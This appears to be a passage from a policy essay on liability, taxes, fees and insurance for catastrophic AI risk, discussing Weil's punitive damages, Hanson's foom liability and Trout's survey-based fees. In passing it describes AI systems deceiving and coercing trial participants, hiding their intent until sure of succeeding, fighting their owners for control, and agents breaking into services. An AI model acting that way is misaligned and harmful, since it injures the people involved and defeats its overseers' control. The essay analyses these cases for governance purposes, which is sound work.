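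The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval, and the founders elect the other three through their Class F share. If the board refused to order a pause, the trust could replace most of the directors. That would take time, and the new directors would still have to overrule a chief executive who is also a founder.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees. Anthropic has created Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on limited matters and no claim on profits. But these employees also hold options and stock units worth a great deal, so most of the people who could overrule the trustees, unlike the trustees themselves, have money at stake in a pause.

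Outside shareholders could sue to enforce the agreement that governs the trust only if they held at least 10% of the votes that belong to neither the trustees nor the founders' special share. They would have to hold them for at least a year beforehand and until the case ended. Sharma notes that this limit doesn't apply to every legal remedy that shareholders have. If shares with ordinary votes make up half the company's value, 10% of them would cost about $80 billion at the price of 3 December. Only a handful of investors in the world could afford that, and two of them, Google and Amazon, would lose business as suppliers if Anthropic stopped growing.

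Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including its effects on cash, customers and staff pay. A delay that pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by 90 days would take about 2.3% off the value of its shares, or $38 billion at the December price. The company has enough cash to get through it. Sharma also recommends that companies decide in advance who may override a pause, and record that person's name and reasons before the release goes ahead. Executives who had to sign such a record would find it harder to claim later that nobody had made the decision.

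## Ways to charge for extinction risk before it happens

A pause costs Anthropic's shareholders money however carefully the board records who approved it. Lawmakers could change that by charging companies for the extinction risk they take. Nobody can collect after an extinction, so companies would have to pay either before they take the risk or after a smaller accident. The charge would also have to rise with the risk. A flat tax on AI companies wouldn't help, because they would owe it whether or not they paused.

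Suppose a charge applies only if the company continues. In the earlier examples, a pause would reduce the employee's stake from $10 million to $7 million and cut the probability of extinction from 20% to 15%. If continuing meant a charge of $2.6 million on her stake, payable if people survive, her expected payoff would be slightly higher with a pause.

A charge could also stop a race if every competitor had to pay it. In the example with two rival companies, owners made more money if their company continued, whether or not the other one paused. A charge of $3 million on each $10 million stake in a company that continued would reverse this, so both companies would pause without an agreement.

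### What the full price would be

A *Pigouvian tax* on an activity equals the harm it does to other people. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a developer would owe the following for a single training run.

| Chance that the run kills everyone | Tax | Tax per person alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | 1 cent |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 40,000 | $2 trillion | $250 |
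| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | $100,000 |

A company worth $2 trillion couldn't pay the full tax on an extinction risk above 1 in 40,000, so the tax would effectively ban any training run judged to carry even a 1% risk.

A much smaller charge could change owners' decisions, because it only has to exceed what they gain by continuing. For the owners of a $2 trillion company, the equivalent of the employee's $2.6 million is $520 billion. The harm from five extra percentage points of risk is nearly 8,000 times that amount.

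### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes charging companies for extinction risk when a *near miss* happens. A near miss is a harmful event short of extinction that shows a larger catastrophe was possible and leaves courts able to act. Courts would make the company pay *punitive damages*, an amount on top of compensation for the victim's losses.

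In his main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. This shows that the system doesn't do what its makers intended, though relatively few people got hurt. Its makers could not have been sure beforehand that the harm would be so limited. If they had taken a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, they would owe a millionth of the value of everyone's lives, or $80 billion on the figures above.

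Weil divides this sum among the victims with a formula that he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each victim receives

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, such as extinction. CP is the compensation this victim is due, and CT is the total for all victims. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the larger risk. EP is 1 if halving the danger to the victim would halve the larger risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce the larger risk by 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all injuries.

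Suppose N is $1 billion and the trial injured two groups of patients, with each group due $10 million in compensation. The AI deceived one group and gave the other the wrong dose because of an arithmetic error. If EP is 1 for deception and 0.2 for the arithmetic error, the deceived patients receive about $833 million in punitive damages and the others about $167 million. The company therefore gains most by preventing deception, which is much closer than an arithmetic error to what an AI would do if it were trying to escape human control.

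The two awards add up to $1 billion, but the company might never have had to pay it. If there was only a 1% chance of a near miss that reached court, the company expected to pay just $10 million for imposing an expected harm of $1 billion. To make it expect to pay the full amount, a court would have to divide the expected harm by the chance of a near miss:

$1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion.

Weil's formula gives this answer if CT is the compensation expected before the trial began, which is how he defines it. But he also describes estimating CT by finding out how much harm the system actually did, which gives $1 billion. The two readings differ by a factor of 100, so lawmakers would need to settle which one applies. The larger figure fits the purpose better. It also follows the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's principle that damages should be higher when the wrongdoer is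 less likely to face a lawsuit, which comes up in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

Many companies couldn't pay $100 billion, so they would be judgment-proof again. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. A developer would then also have to persuade a cautious insurer before it could train or release a model. But he told AXRP that insurance policies seem to stop at around $10 billion.

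Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. On the figures above, a company that could pay $2 trillion would need to expect 40,000 near misses for every extinction before damages could cover the full harm. If the chance of extinction were 1%, it would need to expect 400 near misses, and the first would bankrupt it.

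Damages that large would also bankrupt the company after a near miss, so its owners would lose the same amount whether the chance of extinction had been 0.1% or 10%. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting damages at a small fraction of the harm, so that a company that took ten times the risk would still pay more.

### Who would decide how dangerous the system was

A jury would have to estimate N after hearing experts for each side. Weil wants the jury to ask what a reasonable person with the company's information would have thought when the company decided to train or release the system. Researchers could help by testing how likely it is that a system could cause each kind of disaster, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. Weil isn't very worried about mistakes, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average, and juries' overestimates and underestimates should roughly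 cancel out.

Juries' errors in estimating damages cancel out only if the company can pay the overestimates. Suppose the right figure is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. A company with $100 billion would pay either $20 billion or its full $100 billion, which averages $60 billion.

It's also doubtful that near misses resemble extinction closely enough. A system that could kill everyone might behave well until it was sure of succeeding, leaving no smaller accident to sue over. Weil thinks some systems would try too early, or would care only about a narrow goal and not mind getting caught. But he acknowledges that his proposal would do little about dangers that give no warning, and that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making extinction less likely. Companies might also hide near misses, since a company facing $100 billion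 in damages would have far more reason to keep quiet than Google had about Gemini's hacking.

American courts probably wouldn't award these damages without new legislation. They generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits the size of such damages relative to the victim's compensation. Weil told AXRP that judges could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but that he doesn't expect them to. He also pointed out that in almost every state, a dead person's family can sue for what they lost but not for the value of life to the person who died. A court that applied this strictly to a quick and painless extinction would set the damages at zero, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss.

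State legislatures could fix both problems, but Weil says their changes to liability law almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that a law making companies pay for the risks they create will look moderate if politicians start to consider bans.

### Foom liability

Some researchers worry about "foom", in which an AI improves itself so rapidly that its owners lose control. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is less likely than they do, and in *Foom Liability* he looks for a policy that would help if the danger is real and do little harm otherwise. He argues that foom would require many unusual things to happen together, so there should be many cases where only some of them happen. Companies that had to pay heavily for these partial cases would also try to prevent the full disaster.

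His damages are

D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>,

where H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M and F. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others, or its owners monitored it negligently.

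Suppose M and H are each $10 million and F is 3. The company owes $20 million if none of the conditions applies, $1.6 billion if four apply and $131 billion if all eight apply. Because of M, an alarming incident is expensive even if it hardly hurt anyone. Hanson would make companies strictly liable, however careful they had been, and require insurance.

Nobody has to estimate the probability of extinction to use this formula, which is its great advantage over Weil's. However, some of the conditions are less clear than they look. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents were fighting their owner for control when they broke into Hugging Face, and a yes would triple the bill. Weil also objects that Hanson gives every condition the same weight, although some are surely more dangerous than others. He would accept a fixed formula if researchers could find one that tracked the risk better.

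A forum post also called *Foom Liability* argues that Hanson's rule is better than any likely pause or ban, and proposes requiring the most ambitious developers worldwide to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. Its author at first thought the rule would amount to a near-total ban. Whether it would depends mainly on M and F, which Hanson leaves open.

### Government fees and a survey of experts

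Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that damages after a near miss would make companies much safer. The amounts would be so unpredictable that a company might find good lawyers a better investment than safety research. He proposes instead that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. In return, the government would cover damages from disasters too large for private insurers. The government couldn't pay anyone after an extinction, so for that risk the fee would only be a tax.

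Government officials would put a cost on each kind of disaster, and experts surveyed each year would estimate the probabilities. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so Trout would use a method of rewarding the experts that doesn't depend on the outcome. This method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, was published by Drazen Prelec in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted.

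Suppose the government asks experts whether a training run of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If 40% say yes when the group had predicted 25%, those who said yes earn a reward and those who said no lose out. The method encourages honesty because people usually assume that others are somewhat likely to share their opinion. An expert who privately believes the answer is yes will tend to expect more yeses than her colleagues do, so she should expect yes to be more common than the group predicts. This works only if she thinks most of the others are answering honestly.

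Developers know things that outsiders don't, so Trout would include them in the survey. He would ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee, so that it couldn't lower the fee by understating the danger. Its answers would still affect its rivals' fees, which it has no reason to keep low. He would also fine developers who colluded and reward people who reported them.

A survey like this might reveal what experts really believe, but their beliefs could still be wrong. If half of them honestly said 0.1% and the other half 20%, the ordinary average would be about 10%, while the geometric average, which forecasters often prefer, would be about 1.4%. The fee would be about seven times higher if the government used the ordinary average.

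Trout recommends basing the fee on how much computing a training run uses, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. This seems to repeat a mistake he finds in the fees American nuclear plants used to pay. The government based those fees on a plant's maximum power, so operators couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely. Similarly, two developers training equally large models would pay the same fee even if one had worked on safety for months. Weil makes this objection to AI taxes in general, because models of the same size may not be equally dangerous, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage.

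Fees could fall in later years if experts thought the whole industry had become safer. Trout would also spend the fees on safety research through *quadratic financing*, which adds more public money to projects that several developers support. If three developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would bring the total to $9 million, but it would add nothing to $3 million from a single developer.

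In 2023, Nate Soares similarly suggested that AI companies should have to buy "apocalypse insurance" at premiums that would make reckless development unaffordable. Ordinary insurers wouldn't charge such premiums, because a policy covering only extinction would never produce a claim and competition would push its price towards zero. Someone else would have to set the price, and the people at risk would have to be paid in advance. At a risk of 1 in 1 million, that would be $10 each. Plenty of people might accept this, but those who refused would face the same risk as everyone else.

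### What private insurers could cover

Private insurers might still help to prevent smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes companies safer, even though it also protects them from the cost of their mistakes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund this research. He thinks developers' existing policies probably cover most of the small harms AI has caused so far, such as losses from answers it made up, but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

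The largest insurance policies are in the low billions of dollars, and a company that combines several can get at most about $20 billion of cover. Trout therefore asked whether AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion. Using figures from about mid-2025, he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that paying that much might well bankrupt Anthropic, then worth around $60 billion. Since its share sales in November 2026, Anthropic has had enough cash to pay it easily.

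This strengthens Trout's view that inability to pay is not the main reason leading developers take too little care. He puts more weight on the race for customers, founders' overconfidence and rivals' ability to copy safety research without paying for it. He thinks neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

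Trout leaves extinction out of his insurance proposal because no commercial insurer could cover it. Like advocates of unlimited liability, he relies on precautions against smaller catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction. He would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or infrastructure failures. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, since that insurer would have little independence.

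Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year. There might be no willing sellers above $500 million. The government could then either encourage developers to set up a mutual (an insurer they would own together) or force existing insurers to share the risk.

Even at an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. That is far too little to make shareholders want a pause that would cost them hundreds of billions. The insurer's conditions could matter more than its price. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who regularly inspect the nuclear plants it covers, and it adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find.

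Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which AI companies are safer, given how much trouble insurers have had with cybersecurity. Trout replies that insurers can demand particular safeguards without pricing each company's risk exactly, and that a government agency would find the job just as hard. His own survey finds that insurers have priced large cyberattacks fairly well but failed to anticipate the terrorist attacks of September 2001 or the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI disaster might have more in common with those events than with a cyberattack.

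Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that if the company that caused a disaster couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. For example, if a company with $10 billion did $100 billion of damage and four other developers split the remainder equally, each would owe $22.5 billion.

Each developer would then have a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, an incentive missing from most models of the AI race. It might demand to inspect their safety work, or support a joint pause if it didn't like what it found. But careful companies would pay for careless ones, and a developer would bear less of the cost of its own disasters whenever its rivals were richer than its insurers. The rule also wouldn't make anyone pay more if the disaster were extinction. It could help with near misses, because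 five companies can pay larger punitive damages than one.

### Whether developers would move abroad

Strict charges in one country could push AI development to another. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, replies that foreign developers would still be liable if they hurt people in a country with strong liability laws. But that country's courts might struggle to collect damages if the developer had few assets there. He suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments.

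Such treaties would help only after a near miss had injured somebody. A country could charge for the risk beforehand by making foreign developers pay the same fee as domestic ones before selling to its customers. That might work for a large market such as the United States, where the leading companies also have many of their investors and data centres. The fee wouldn't reach a developer that sold only in its own country, or a government that built its own AI. Weil notes that governments can often refuse to be sued, and that officials care more about politics than about damages.

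A developer moving abroad is a particularly serious problem with extinction risk, because the country that drove it away would be in just as much danger as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hanson calls the "top foom doomer", said he could see foom liability helping if enforced worldwide.

### What developers have to pay for now

Anthropic told investors that it may not be able to insure itself adequately against lawsuits over harm its models cause. According to CBS News, it warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This gives shareholders a reason to worry about incidents that people survive, because the company would have to pay any uninsured damages itself.

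At the end of 2026, no law in force in California, Illinois, New York or the European Union appears to make developers pay in proportion to the catastrophic risk they create. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for breaking its AI Act. For Anthropic that could be about $2 billion, but the maximum would be the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

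Victims can also sue under ordinary liability law. In the United States, they would usually have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil compares this to the case of a driver who hits a pedestrian with a large SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a big car or should have made the trip.

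Weil would prefer courts to apply strict liability to the most advanced AI, as they do to dynamite and pet tigers. He considers this a much smaller legal change than the punitive damages he proposes, though he doesn't expect courts to make it by default. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he also disagrees with scholars who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. One advantage of liability is that lawmakers don't have to know which precautions work, because companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to find out.

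Under current negligence law, a developer that followed the industry's usual safety practices would probably not be liable just for deciding not to pause.
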